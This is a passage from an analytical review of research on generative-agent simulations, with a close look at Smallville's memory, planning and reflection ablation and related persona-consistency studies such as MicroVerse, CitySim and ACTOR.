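Few experiments address this. According to *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026), almost all work on agents that reflect or improve themselves focuses on task performance, and the agents change a skill, a memory store or a policy rather than a lasting disposition.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) comes closer, because it removes reflection and measures a disposition in the agents' choices. Its agents play a donation game, in which a player can give something up to benefit another, and gossip about how others have behaved. The effect of removing reflection depended on the underlying model. Agents on Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B stopped cooperating altogether, while agents on o4-mini, and on DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode, still cooperated almost all the time. The paper concludes that weaker reasoners need reflection and stronger ones do not. That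 is plausible, and it suggests that a current model might work out Wolfgang's birthday present from the raw conversations. But GPT-4o-mini, an older model than Kimi-K2, also kept cooperating in more than 90 per cent of cases, so reasoning ability cannot be the whole explanation.

*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of self-description. It placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a desert where water is scarce and agents can die. The characters range from a teacher looking for her lost pupils to a raider who despises weakness. Each has an original profile that never changes and a current profile that the model may rewrite when it reflects. The current profile lists the character's values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. As in Smallville, a reflection starts when the importance of new memories passes a threshold.

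Ng and colleagues varied that threshold in three runs of 40 time steps:

| Reflection threshold | Agents that rewrote their profile | Average time step of first rewrite | Survivors out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 | 12 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 | 17 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 | 10 |

More opportunities to reflect led to more rewriting. The numbers support little beyond that, because there was only one run per threshold and agents that died could no longer revise their profiles. Even at the lowest threshold, four-fifths of the agents did not change their profiles.

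In nine longer runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles, and 27 of these were resolutions not to deceive themselves. Seraveth, a disgraced negotiator, wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The teacher resolved not to call her fear caution, and a cult leader resolved not to disguise her will to power in spiritual language. These characters have little in common except the model that writes their reflections, which suggests that some of the model's own character enters the persona with each reflection. At each of the two lower thresholds in the threshold runs, the ruthless characters also gained two boundaries that protect others. The persona selection model would predict such a movement towards the Assistant.

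Ng and colleagues do not claim this. In the reflection prompt, they show the model both profiles and ask whether the agent has changed, which may encourage it to admit that it has. The setting, a desert full of desperate people, may also elicit familiar moral language. They have not yet run the same world with agents that have no persona, which would help separate the model's contribution from the persona's. They also measured what the agents wrote about themselves, not whether the agents behaved differently afterwards.

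In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a standard personality questionnaire instead. They gave 100 personas to each of 11 models and had every persona answer 44 questions on the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). Each persona then learned of a life event, such as a divorce or a promotion, wrote a first-person reflection on it and answered the questions again. Scores changed more than when personas simply took the test twice, and the shift was still detectable after three turns of unrelated conversation. The shift only partly matched the choices the personas made in concrete scenarios, and how closely it matched depended on the model.

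The personas' scores shifted about as often in cases where psychologists have documented no typical human change as in cases where they have documented one. The personas also differed from one another in their reactions three to four times less than people do. A hundred characters with different descriptions responded to a divorce in much the same way, which again suggests that the shared model shapes the reflection more than the description does. But every persona learned of the event and wrote about it, so the writing may have added nothing to the effect of the news. A group that heard the news and took the second questionnaire without writing would settle this, but the four robustness checks that Wang and colleagues describe do not include one.

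## Stored plans and consistency of action

Reflections describe an agent, but each agent must also choose an action at every step of the game. Park and colleagues added stored plans so that these actions would make sense together over a day. A stored plan is a sequence of intended actions that the agent writes down and consults later.

### Three lunches

Without a plan, the scaffold only gives the model Klaus Mueller's background and the current time and asks what he should do now. According to Park and colleagues, Klaus then eats lunch at 12, again at 12:30 and again at 1. Each answer makes sense by itself, since 12:30 is a normal time for a student to have lunch. The mistake is that he eats lunch three times, and no single call to the model covers the whole sequence.

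More realistic answers would not solve this. If real students eat exactly one lunch a day and are equally likely to have it at 12, 12:30 or 1, a model that has learned this pattern perfectly, but is given only the time, will choose lunch with probability 1/3 on each of the three occasions. Klaus then skips lunch on (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent, of days and eats it at least twice on about 26 per cent. If the model instead always picks the most likely activity, and no other activity is as common as lunch at those times, he eats three lunches every day.

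With a plan, Klaus has lunch at Hobbs Cafe at 12 while reading, works on his research paper in the library at 1 and takes a walk in the park at 3. But he may not need the plan to avoid a second lunch, since a record that he has just eaten would probably be enough, at least with a current model. Plans have a clearer advantage when an action only makes sense because of what comes later. A painter who means to paint for four hours has to gather materials and mix paint first and leave time to clean up, and a record of the morning isn't enough to schedule that.

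### How the scaffold plans Eddy's day

The prompt used to plan Eddy Lin's Wednesday contains his summary description, including his excitement about his new composition and his wish to spend more hours on it in the coming days. A summary of his Tuesday follows, from his morning routine at 7 to getting ready for bed around 10. The prompt ends with the start of a numbered list of Eddy's plan for today in broad strokes, and the model completes the list.

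This first plan divides the day into five to eight parts. Eddy plans to get up at 8, go to classes at 10, work on his composition from 1 to 5, have dinner at 5:30, then finish his assignments and go to bed by 11. The scaffold saves this plan in the memory stream.

The model then breaks the parts down into hours. At 1 p.m. Eddy brainstorms ideas for the piece, and at 4 he takes a break before reviewing and polishing it. Finally, the model divides the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, so that Eddy has a light snack at 4 and takes a short walk around his workspace at 4:05. The scaffold adds this detail only for the near future, because the plan will probably change before the evening. The model also chooses a place for each entry by working down through the areas Eddy knows, such as from the Lin family's house to its garden.

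The plan can change at any time step. The scaffold shows the model what the agent has just observed and prompts it to decide whether the agent should react or continue with the plan. A painter who notices the easel in front of him will probably continue. If the model decides that John should speak to Eddy in the garden, the scaffold regenerates John's plan from that moment. Because the reaction involves another agent, the scaffold also has the model write their conversation.

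Replanning lets agents deal with surprises, but it may also make them drop some of their intentions. The scaffold regenerates the plan for the whole rest of the day, including parts that the surprise did not affect. An agent who stops to chat at 4:30 could miss an appointment at 5 if the new plan omits it. Park and colleagues suggest, as an optimisation, replacing only the parts that have to change. This might also make the agents more reliable.

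### Keeping a timetable and acting in character

An agent's day could be coherent without being specific to that agent. Klaus and Eddy both start work at 1 and go for a walk later in the afternoon. If we replaced Eddy's composition with a paper on gentrification, most of his afternoon would suit Klaus just as well. The four hours of composing do seem to follow from Eddy's wish to spend more time on his music. But Park and colleagues print only the first and last items of his Tuesday, so a reader can't tell whether four hours is an increase.

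The interview questions about plans also mostly test whether agents know their schedules. Klaus, for example, says that he will be working on his paper in the library at 6 pm and that he will have just finished lunch at Hobbs Cafe by 1 pm, but an agent with no personality could give similar answers.

The Valentine's party is a better test of whether agents act on what they say about themselves. Park and colleagues gave Isabella the intention of holding a party at Hobbs Cafe from 5 to 7 pm on 14 February, and gave Maria a crush on Klaus. Without further instruction, Isabella invited the people she met and spent the afternoon of 13 February decorating the café with Maria's help. That night Maria asked Klaus to come with her. Twelve agents were invited and five came, including Maria and Klaus. The crush in Maria's description led her to invite Klaus one day and go to the café at the right time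 the next.

Park and colleagues interviewed the seven agents who did not attend the party. Three cited conflicts. One of them, the painter Rajiv, said he was focusing on his upcoming show, which is at least as in character for a committed artist as going to a party. The other four said they were interested in coming but had not planned to.

Those four may have drawn on different memories when they planned and when they talked. The prompt for the day's plan contains an agent's summary description and a summary of the previous day, so an invitation that neither summary mentions will not affect the plan. When someone asks about the party, the scaffold searches for memories of it and adds the invitation to the model's prompt. If so, the agents did want to go, but that wish did not carry over into the next day's plan.

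The absent agents' stated interest in the party may also have come from the model. Park and colleagues found the agents too cooperative and suspect instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Isabella rarely turned down other agents' suggestions for her party, even a Shakespearean reading session. If an agent will express interest in nearly anything an interviewer mentions, its answer is weak evidence of a wish to attend that its plan should have reflected. People also express interest in parties and then don't go. Adding the invitation to the morning's planning prompt would help to separate these explanations, because agents that had forgotten the party should then attend, while those that were only being polite might not.

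The party also can't show how much the plans helped, because Park and colleagues did not run the town a second time without them. It shows only that an agent with a planning system can know about an event, say it is interested and still not go.

*A Visualized Framework for Event Cooperation with Generative Agents* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of coordination more systematically. The agents run on GPT-4o, use an extended version of Smallville's design and plan as the day goes along. In eight scenarios, such as a friends' dinner or a philosophy lecture, either every participant knew about the event from the start or only the host knew and had to invite the others. When only the host knew, the average score for fulfilling one's role fell from 7.04 to 3.21 out of 10, and the score for being in the right place fell from 8.69 to 4.50. The score for consistency with the agents'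 daily requirements went from 7.87 to 8.07, so agents can evidently keep up their ordinary routine while failing at the event they are supposed to attend.

These scores came from GPT-4o mini, and Tian and colleagues attribute the drop to failures both to invite others and to take part. Some agents may never have heard of the event, so their absence is not evidence of their character. The four absentees in Smallville are more informative because they knew about the event.

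### Adding goals to personas

Smallville's plans record what an agent will do and when, but not necessarily why. *Humanoid Agents* (2023) keeps Smallville's step-by-step planning and adds changing emotions and basic needs that can override the plan, so an agent that is very hungry three hours before its next meal can have a snack. This makes the agent's day more believable, but it does little to distinguish one character from another, because almost anyone would eat when hungry.

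Goals can do more, because two people in the same situation may want different things. In *Outwit, Outplay, Out-Generate*, Thudium, Cimini and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania built a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*, in which contestants vote one another out until one is left. All the agents ran on GPT-4. Each had a persona defined by scores from 0 to 100 on scales such as passive to assertive. The scaffold turned these scores into adjectives, and the system prompt always included a summary of the persona.

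The goals module is an alternative to Smallville's daily plan. At the start of each round, the model sets goals at three levels of priority. It bases them on the persona, the agent's reflections, the agent's goals from the previous two rounds and a rating of how far it achieved those earlier goals. One contestant, Akua, began with the goal of finding a hidden idol, narrowed the search to the jungle or the well, and found the idol in the jungle two rounds later. A second module, impressions, stores the agent's ideas about what the other players think.

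Thudium and colleagues ran 23 games with eight personas to test whether the goal and impression modules helped. In each game, they randomly gave two agents both modules, two only goals, two only impressions and two neither. The four groups finished in similar positions on average (p = 0.48).

Personas made a large difference. In 17 games between three charismatic and three aloof agents, all with both modules, the charismatic agents won 82 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They started conversations three to four times as often, while the aloof agents searched and moved around the map nearly twice as much. The charismatic agents' advantage disappeared when two of them played against four aloof agents. They won 7 of those 21 games, exactly the share expected by chance.

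The experiment varied personas more sharply than goals, so it is weak evidence that only personas matter. The charismatic and aloof agents had opposite extremes on every trait, and the game rewards charm. Removing the goals module took away less than it seems, because every agent still reflected after each round on which strategies had worked and how to adjust its overall plan. The agents without the module therefore still had written intentions in memory.

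Goals did help in a simpler game, in which pairs of agents with similar explorer personas only had to find the idol. Agents with goals alone found it faster than agents with neither module (p = 0.04), although agents with both modules showed no significant advantage. Thudium and colleagues also report that in the voting game, agents with goals concentrated on a target, while those without goals voted inconsistently against various players. This result bears most directly on consistent action, but it is a qualitative observation without a count. Some of the strategy may also have come from the model itself, since agents sometimes quoted the show's slogan without having been given it.

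Even with goals, the agents did not keep their word. Agents told to disagree often did so in the first line of a conversation and then drifted towards compromise. The scaffold stored the agreement in memory, but the agents kept changing their minds about their allies. In one late round, Akua repeatedly promised Marisol an alliance and then voted her out as a possible threat. In *Survivor*, that could be good play by a cunning character, or it could happen because the model is agreeable in conversation and the voting prompt asks for strategy.

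### Do plans carry character?

Eddy's plan could keep him in character by holding him to a choice. If his description allows for an afternoon of composing or an afternoon with friends, a stored plan keeps him doing one of them for four hours. Testing whether this matters for the persona would require removing only the plan and checking whether Eddy still acts in character. The Smallville ablation can't answer this question because it tested interview answers rather than actions. The *Survivor* games come closer to this test because they kept the personas and removed the goals, but they mainly measured success in the game.

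The nearest test is *CitySim* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025), which simulates a thousand residents of Tokyo. The residents' personas, including habits and personality traits, come from surveys. The planner schedules sleep and work first, then meals and errands, and leaves the free time open. When a free period arrives, the model proposes three activities, predicts how the resident would feel after each and picks one. Residents also have long-term goals, which the model revises monthly or after an event such as a change of job.

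Bougie and Watanabe removed the components one at a time and had GPT-4o rate how human the behaviour seemed, from 1 to 5:

| Version | Daily activities | Dialogue | Travel | Reactions to events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.37 | 4.23 | 4.14 | 4.09 |
| Without step-by-step planning | 3.72 | 3.85 | 3.80 | 3.65 |
| Without long-term goals | 3.80 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.70 |
| Without persona | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.72 | 3.58 |

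Removing the planner lowered the score for daily activities by 0.65 points, slightly less than the 0.77 points lost by removing the persona. The difference was larger in dialogue, where removing the planner lowered the score by 0.38 points and removing the persona lowered it by 0.63. This is roughly what we would expect if plans mainly organise action, while the persona also affects how an agent talks.

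But a resident can seem human while acting out of character. If a shy early riser starts spending his nights at karaoke bars, a judge of human-likeness might not object. Bougie and Watanabe checked whether behaviour fitted the agent's profile when they compared whole systems, but they report only human-likeness for the ablation. They also acknowledge that language models tend to favour text in their own style, and here one OpenAI model was judging another.

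Experiments that remove the persona have the opposite problem, because goals often depend on the persona. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated stories, replaces a character's profile with one generic sentence but keeps the character's name, location and factual memories. This also removes the character's motivation and initial goal, and the system derives new ones from the generic sentence. A change in behaviour could therefore come from losing the persona or from losing the original motivation and goal.

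*Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports that a persona may not be necessary for a varied life. Five agents built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent 30 hours on a simulated island without their persona file and with a much shorter system prompt. They took up about as wide a range of activities as agents that had the file. However, they kept their memory files, and a similar range across the group doesn't mean that any one agent behaved as it would have with its persona.

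The missing experiment would need a measure of character that doesn't reward an orderly schedule. *EvolvingWorld* (2026), a framework for role play in literary worlds, has a suitable one. It assesses whether a character would still be recognisable with its name hidden, and gives separate scores for whether a core motivation keeps driving decisions and whether behaviour stays within the profile. An experimenter could run Eddy with his own plan, with only a record of what he has done so far, and with Klaus's plan, keeping his description the same each time. If readers could identify him equally well with and without his own plan, the plan would only be organising his schedule. If Eddy, given Klaus's plan, spent the afternoon in the library reading about gentrification, the plan would have overridden his description.

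## What the Smallville ablation measured

Park and colleagues tested their architecture by interviewing the agents. After two game days, each agent answered 25 questions several times, with access to all, part or none of its memory stream. One hundred people then ranked the answers by how believable they seemed. Park and colleagues conclude that observation, planning and reflection each contribute critically to believable behaviour. The results are good evidence that an agent needs its records to talk convincingly about its life, but they leave largely open whether its character depends on them.

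### The interviews

Agents answered five questions in each of five categories. For self-knowledge, they had to introduce themselves or describe a typical weekday. For memory, they had to say who somebody was or who was running for mayor, and for plans, what they would be doing at a certain hour. For reactions, they had to say how they would respond to unexpected events, such as a burning breakfast. For reflections, they had to show insight into themselves or others, for example by saying which book an acquaintance would like.

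The full scaffold could retrieve observations, reflections and plans. One reduced version had no access to reflections, another had no access to reflections or plans, and a third had no access to anything in the memory stream. For a human baseline, Park and colleagues recruited a different crowdworker for each of the 25 agents. Each worker watched a replay of the agent's life, read its memory stream and wrote answers in its voice.

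Each evaluator watched a replay of one agent's life and could look up everything in its memory stream. The evaluator then saw one question from each category, with the answers from all five conditions, and ranked the conditions. The whole task took about half an hour. The simulation covered a game minute every second, so replaying two game days at that speed would take 48 minutes. The evaluators must therefore have watched the replay faster or only in part, and they probably relied on the memory stream to check details.

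Abigail Chen, an animator, gave one of the clearest examples of the difference between conditions. With her memories, she called Rajiv Patel "an incredible person" and mentioned his enthusiasm for poetry and artwork. Without her observations, she denied knowing him. The denial would sound natural to a stranger, but an evaluator could see from the memory stream that the two knew each other.

### From rankings to odds

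Park and colleagues used TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to rate video-game players, to convert the rankings into a rating for each condition. They treated each ranking as a game between the five conditions.

Herbrich, Minka and Graepel's *TrueSkill* distinguishes variation in a player's performance from uncertainty about the player's skill. Skill is fixed, but a player performs better in some games than in others, and the standard deviation of these performances is β. Skill is also unknown, so the system keeps an estimate of it with mean μ and standard deviation σ. As more results come in, σ shrinks, while β stays the same.

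The documentation of the TrueSkill package for Python gives a default β of 25/6, or about 4.17, and a formula for the chance that player A beats player B:

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. For the full version against the one with no memory, the difference in ratings is 8.68 and the denominator is 5.98, which gives a ratio of 1.45. Φ(1.45) is about 0.93. Park and colleagues do not state which β they used, so the odds in the last column assume the default.

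| Condition | Rating (μ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Chance that the full version ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 | 0.72 | – |
| No reflection | 26.88 | 0.69 | 69% |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 | 0.68 | 76% |
| Human crowdworkers | 22.95 | 0.69 | 88% |
| Nothing from the memory stream | 21.21 | 0.70 | 93% |

An evaluator would therefore prefer the version without reflections to the full version in nearly a third of comparisons. Reflection helps, but someone who talked to each version once could easily conclude that it hurts.

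Park and colleagues also tested the raw ranks for statistical significance. A Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether the conditions' ranks differ by more than expected by chance, gave H(4) = 150.29 and p < 0.001. They compared the conditions in pairs with Dunn tests, correcting for the number of comparisons. Every pair differed at p < 0.001 except the crowdworkers and the version with no memory. The Kruskal-Wallis test assumes separate groups, but every evaluator ranked all five conditions, so a Friedman test would have suited the design better. The overall differences are so large that it would have led to the same conclusion.

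H also gives a rough check on the assumed β. If each evaluator produced one ranking, the odds in the table imply an H of about 179. The reported value is somewhat lower, which suggests that the default β is about right and that the true odds were perhaps two or three percentage points closer to even. If the evaluators had ranked the answers to each question separately, giving 500 rankings, H would have been nearly 900, so each evaluator apparently gave a single verdict on all five answers. A version could therefore match the full one on self-knowledge and reactions but lose almost every time because it did badly on the other three questions. Park and colleagues do not break the results down by category.

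### The human baseline

The crowdworkers' low rating is the strangest result. They had read the memory streams, so they could have found out that Abigail knew Rajiv, but their answers did not rank significantly above those of a model with no memory. The evaluators must have rewarded something besides accurate recall. Perhaps the crowdworkers wrote less or put less effort into looking things up, but the paper doesn't report how long the answers were.

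Park and colleagues lightly checked the quality of the human answers. The first author read each worker's description of a typical weekday to see whether it was coherent and in the agent's voice. Four of the 25 sets of answers failed, and other workers wrote replacements. Park and colleagues intended the baseline to establish a basic level of competence, and explicitly do not claim that it represents the best a person could do.

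Stanford HAI's article *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* reports that the human role-players did much worse than every version of the agents except the most reduced one. This is accurate, but it shows only that the agents did better than strangers imitating characters from a video game, not that they seemed more human than people do. A novelist or an actor might have done much better than those strangers.

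### An effect size of eight standard deviations

Park and colleagues report that the full version outperformed the one with no memory by a Cohen's d of 8.16. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual measurements, so it indicates how much two groups overlap. If d really were 8.16, evaluators would prefer the version with no memory about once in 250 million comparisons, rather than the roughly seven in a hundred implied by the odds above.

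The calculation divides by σ, which Microsoft describes as the spread of the system's belief about a player's skill. σ therefore measures uncertainty about the rating, not how much judgements vary between evaluators. With more evaluators, σ would fall and the supposed effect size would rise, even if the new evaluators judged exactly as the first hundred did. Dividing by β is closer to what Cohen's d is meant to express, and gives 8.68 / 4.17, or about 2.1, which is still a large effect.

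The figure of 8.16 also seems to come from a different pair of conditions. Dividing the difference between the full version and the one with no memory by σ gives 12.2. Using the version without reflections instead of the full version gives (26.88 − 21.21) / 0.695 = 8.16. This error doesn't affect the ratings or the significance tests, but anyone who quotes 8.16 as the effect of the full architecture is repeating the error and using a misleading measure.

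### What each removal cost

Removing reflections lowered the rating by 3.01 points. Removing plans as well lowered it by another 1.24, and removing observations by a further 4.43. Under the same assumption about β, a version with plans but no reflections would rank above one with neither in 58 per cent of comparisons. A version with only observations would rank above one with none of the three in 77 per cent, so the word "critically" fits observations much better than plans.

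The measured effects depend on the order of removal. Park and colleagues removed plans only after removing reflections. Suppose that a reflection that Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research and a plan to spend the afternoon on his paper both support the same answer. Removing the reflection would then do little harm because the plan would still be there, and removing the plan afterwards would do much more, so the experiment would overestimate the value of planning. But if the model uses a plan well only when a reflection explains it, removing the reflection would already destroy most of the plan's value, and the experiment would underestimate the value of planning.

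The experiment covered four of the eight possible combinations of the three components. It left out reflections without observations, which would be particularly useful for studying personas because it would show whether Klaus can keep up his character from general conclusions about himself, with no record of the events that led to them.

The case for a separate effect of planning is also less secure than its p-value suggests. The two versions that differ only in planning are 1.24 points apart, a difference that is significant at p < 0.001. The two lowest conditions, the crowdworkers and the version with no memory, are 1.74 points apart, but that difference is not significant. TrueSkill updates its ratings one game at a time while the Dunn test compares average ranks, so the two methods can disagree to some extent. But all the conditions received the same number of ranks, so we would expect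 the larger gap in ratings to go with the more significant result.

An agent that could not retrieve its plan was also almost bound to do worse in the interview, which included questions about its schedule. The disadvantage was rather surprisingly small. The agent's observations may have made up for the missing plan, because a model given a record of where Klaus was at six yesterday can make a good guess about where he will be at six today.

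### Four versions of one life

All four versions answered questions about the same two simulated days, during which the agents had the full architecture. Rerunning the simulation for each version would have left evaluators comparing answers about different events. Park and colleagues describe their estimate as conservative because an agent with a reduced architecture would not have followed the same path.

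This is convincing for planning, because if Klaus had eaten three lunches, he would have had a less believable day to describe. It's less clear for the other components, because a duller, simpler life might also be easier for an agent to describe consistently.

The shared past is a more serious limitation for judging whether a persona persists. The scaffold withheld memories only during the interview, after they had influenced what the agents did. A reflection about Klaus's dedication may have helped lead him to work in the library, and the record of that work remains available when the reflection is withheld. The version without reflections therefore still benefits from them. We also don't learn whether John would have drifted from his description over two days without reflecting, because the simulation was never run that way.

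The effective sample is also smaller than 100. The significance tests treat the 100 rankings as independent, but the rankings concern 25 characters from a single simulation, with about four evaluators for each character. Another hundred evaluators would very probably rank the same answers similarly, but it is less certain that agents in another town would produce the same result.

### Whether the lowest version kept its persona

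The ratings dropped most when the model lost access to the observations, and it may have lost the persona at the same time. An agent's opening paragraph is part of the memory stream, so a version with no access to the stream should have lost the paragraph too. If so, the lowest rating went to a model that had little more than Abigail's name, rather than to one that had her persona but no memories of her past.

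According to the appendix on the agents' summary descriptions, only part of each description comes from retrieved memories, so it could still include the agent's name, age and traits without them. This happens in a reimplementation of Park and colleagues' design for LangChain, a software library for building agents. Its example agent, Tommie, starts without memories. His first summary gives his name, age and traits (anxious, likes design, talkative) and describes him as having no specific core characteristics.

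Other people wrote the LangChain code, so it can't show how the Smallville interviews worked. The released Smallville code includes starting data for each character, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil point to a file called scratch.json among John's initial memories. But the file's existence doesn't establish whether the scaffold included its contents in the interview prompt for the lowest condition, and the paper doesn't state this.

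Its two descriptions of the condition suggest different answers about whether the agent kept the paragraph. According to the first, the agent had no access to anything in the memory stream, which implies that the paragraph was gone. According to the second, the condition effectively represents the previous state of the art, which included a system by some of the same researchers that filled online forums with characters based on short written descriptions. An agent without any description would have had less information than those characters, and the comparison with earlier work would be unfair.

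If the lowest-rated version kept the paragraph describing its persona, the 4.43-point drop measures the effect of losing two days of experience. If it lost the paragraph, the drop also includes the effect of losing the persona, and the ratings don't show how much each contributed. Abigail's failure to recognise Rajiv doesn't settle which happened, since her paragraph may never have mentioned him.

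Asking Abigail to introduce herself might have shown whether her persona survived without her memories. With her full memory, she said that she was 25, passionate about creative projects and always looking for ways to combine art and technology. Park and colleagues do not print the lowest version's answer. A mention of animation would mean that her description had survived in some form, while a vague answer would suggest that the persona was lost with the memories.

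### Believability and stable traits

An agent can be believable while its character changes. After Isabella Rodriguez had gone along with other agents' ideas for her party, she was asked about English literature and said she was very interested in it. Park and colleagues list this as an error because other agents' interests had shaped hers. But an evaluator who looked through her memory stream would have found conversations about a Shakespearean reading, and would have had good reason to rank the answer highly. The experiment could therefore count a change in character in the architecture's favour if the agent remembered the conversations behind it.

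The ablation also could not detect what the underlying model contributed. All four versions ran on the same model, so any trait from its training was probably present in each and would have had little effect on their ranking. Mei Lin, for instance, often greeted her husband John formally, asked politely about his day and ended by telling him it was good talking to him as always. If this manner came from instruction tuning, as Park and colleagues suspect, Mei would have stayed just as polite after losing every memory of John.

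Few of the questions could have revealed such traits anyway. When Klaus is told that his breakfast is burning, he says he would turn off the stove, as nearly anyone would. His reply to a friend in the street is more characteristic, because he apologises for being in a hurry to get to the library. But he answered each question only once, at the end of the simulation, so this reply can't be compared with an earlier one.

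A test of trait stability would need situations in which the characters should choose differently. An experimenter might have a customer ask John for medicine just after closing time, then have the customer ask the same of a colleague described as impatient. The experimenter would repeat comparable situations at the start, after a day and after several weeks, using several copies of each agent to separate lasting traits from chance choices. Judges would try to match the choices to the opening descriptions without seeing the memory streams, so that good recall could not sway them. Some versions of the agents would have only the description, some only the experience, and some neither, to show how the model behaves by default.

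It would also help to have a standard outside the simulation. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1000 People* (2024) created agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people in the United States. A real person can answer the same questions as the agent, and answering them again some weeks later would show how much change is normal. John Lin can be compared only with a one-paragraph description, which does not specify details such as how patient he is at closing time.

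*ID-RAG* comes closer to such a test because it measures agents repeatedly. Its agents keep their identities as a network of facts, separate from their other memories, and retrieve those facts when they act. In simulations of a mayoral election, these agents recalled their identities better than the baseline agents by the fourth time step, on every model tested. This is useful evidence about self-knowledge over time, but it doesn't establish that the agents' choices were more stable, since an agent can correctly recall that it is generous and still behave meanly.

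There appears to be no published replication of the Smallville ablation with a newer model, although Park and colleagues recommended varying the model in future work. Cost may have discouraged people at first, because the original two-day simulation took several days to run and required thousands of dollars' worth of model calls. A stronger model might well narrow the gap between the full version and the one without reflections, but removing the observations should still do serious damage, because a model can't learn from its training that Abigail has met Rajiv.

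## Character descriptions compared with accumulated memories

Smallville stores the paragraph that introduces an agent in the same memory stream as the agent's later experiences, so withholding the stream may have removed both. Later systems keep a profile of what a character is like separate from a memory of what the character has done and seen, so researchers can remove one and keep the other. Most of these systems play characters from novels, because researchers can check against the book what the character knows and does next.

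The results suggest that an agent needs records to know its own past, but that a good description contributes more to its traits and choices than a long record does. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because the description usually summarises the same past, and much of that past remains in the description when an experimenter deletes the records.

### Choosing a character's next action

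Gao, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR*, had language models extract what characters say and do in 143 literary works, and put the events in story order. From this they made 17,560 multiple-choice questions. Each question gives a model a profile of the character at that point in the story, a long-term memory of the character's turning points, a recent memory of actions in the latest scenes, and the current scene. The model then picks the character's next action from four options. The correct option is what the character does in the book. A language model wrote the other three, which had to suit the situation but clash with the character. The score is the percentage of correct picks, so no judge has to rate the answers. Random guessing would score 25 per cent.

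Gao and colleagues trained three small open models, two from the Qwen family and one Llama, to prefer the real action. With all the text in the prompt, the trained models picked it 78 to 86 per cent of the time. Removing either the profile or recent memory lowered the accuracy of all three. Removing long-term memory changed the accuracy of the two Qwen models by at most 0.5 percentage points and slightly improved that of the Llama model.

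A character's more distant past therefore seems to matter little as long as the model has the profile. Training had raised accuracy by about nine points with exactly the same text in the prompt, so in this test a model's skill in using the stored text mattered far more than whether it also had a list of turning points.

Some of the benefit of recent memory has little to do with character. In one question, a chambermaid whose profile gives only her occupation has been alternately teasing a man with revelations about another person's visitors and reassuring him. The correct next line is the reassurance "Certainly not," but the untrained Qwen model picked "I'll tell." Gao and colleagues present this as a case where the sequence of recent behaviour makes up for a thin profile. But any speaker has to follow the thread of a conversation, whatever their personality.

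The questions also favour the profile. The wrong options have to violate the character's personality, values, goals or style, and Gao and colleagues revised them after the profiles existed, so a model with the profile can often rule them out. A reader could answer other questions with little help from a profile or a memory. In one, evidently from Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, a young law student is introduced to a baronet's daughter. The options are that he behaves agreeably, treats her with open disdain, defers slavishly to her father or presses her hand with "ardent presumption". His profile lists his temperament as unknown, and in his only memory he receives the baronet's overtures coldly. The correct answer is that he behaves agreeably, which a reader could guess because the other three options are so extreme.

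### When the profile summarises the past

Gao and colleagues suggest that long-term memory made so little difference because it partly overlaps with the profile. This is very likely, given their procedure. The long-term memory is a list of the character's turning points. After each one, a language model checks whether the character has changed for good and, if so, rewrites the whole profile to include the change. Deleting the long-term memory is therefore rather like deleting Klaus Mueller's observations but keeping the reflections the model drew from them.

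Another question hides the character's name, but he is plainly Ebenezer Scrooge on the morning when his clerk arrives eighteen and a half minutes late. The profile describes a formerly cold man who has become generous. The long-term memory contains his vow to honour Christmas all year round, and the recent memory has him treating children kindly and joining his nephew's party. If an experimenter removed any one of these, the model would still read about his conversion in the other two. The untrained Qwen model had all three and still chose to have Scrooge punish the clerk, so repeating the information does not guarantee behaviour in character.

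Records can also overlap with each other. The law student has done only one thing so far, and it appears in both his recent and his long-term memory, so removing either list still leaves the record in the prompt. This will tend to happen with any character who has little history.

A better design would begin with the bare scene and add one text at a time. If long-term memory alone raised accuracy as much as the profile did, the two would be largely interchangeable, and the tiny loss in the ablation would only mean that the model needs just one of them. If memory alone helped much less, the profile would contribute more than the memories. Gao and colleagues publish prompts for removing the profile and all the memories together, but they discuss results only for removing one component at a time.

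A character description can also reveal the answer to a test question. In *MEMROLE*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested models on LifeChoice, a set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about decisions that characters make in novels. Claude Opus 4.6 made the same choice as the character 85 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent of the time when it was also given the character's motivation. The weakest model's score rose from 63 to 86 per cent. The motivation may help a model reason about the character, but Li and colleagues point out that such text often reveals the choice. For their own dataset, they removed any wording that disclosed the decision or its outcome. A similar check would be useful when a detailed profile seems to keep an agent in character, because the agent may only be repeating what the profile says.

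### Separate stores for knowledge and personality

An agent can also portray a character wrongly by using knowledge the character lacks. In *Dracula*, Lucy writes in her private diary that she plans to keep one in imitation of her friend Mina. Dr Seward has not read this entry, so an agent playing him should not use this fact, even if the system has stored it and the underlying model was trained on the book.

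In *Staying in Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer memory system called ReverieMem to keep such knowledge apart. One layer holds first-person summaries of the scenes in which the character was present. Another holds facts, each tagged with the characters who could know it because they took part, saw it, belong to a group that shares it, or live in a world where everyone knows it. The third, the personality layer, holds patterns of behaviour for different situations, with sample lines from the book. Sherlock Holmes has fifty patterns, including shouting "I've found it!" in his laboratory and calmly telling Watson that he may do as he likes.

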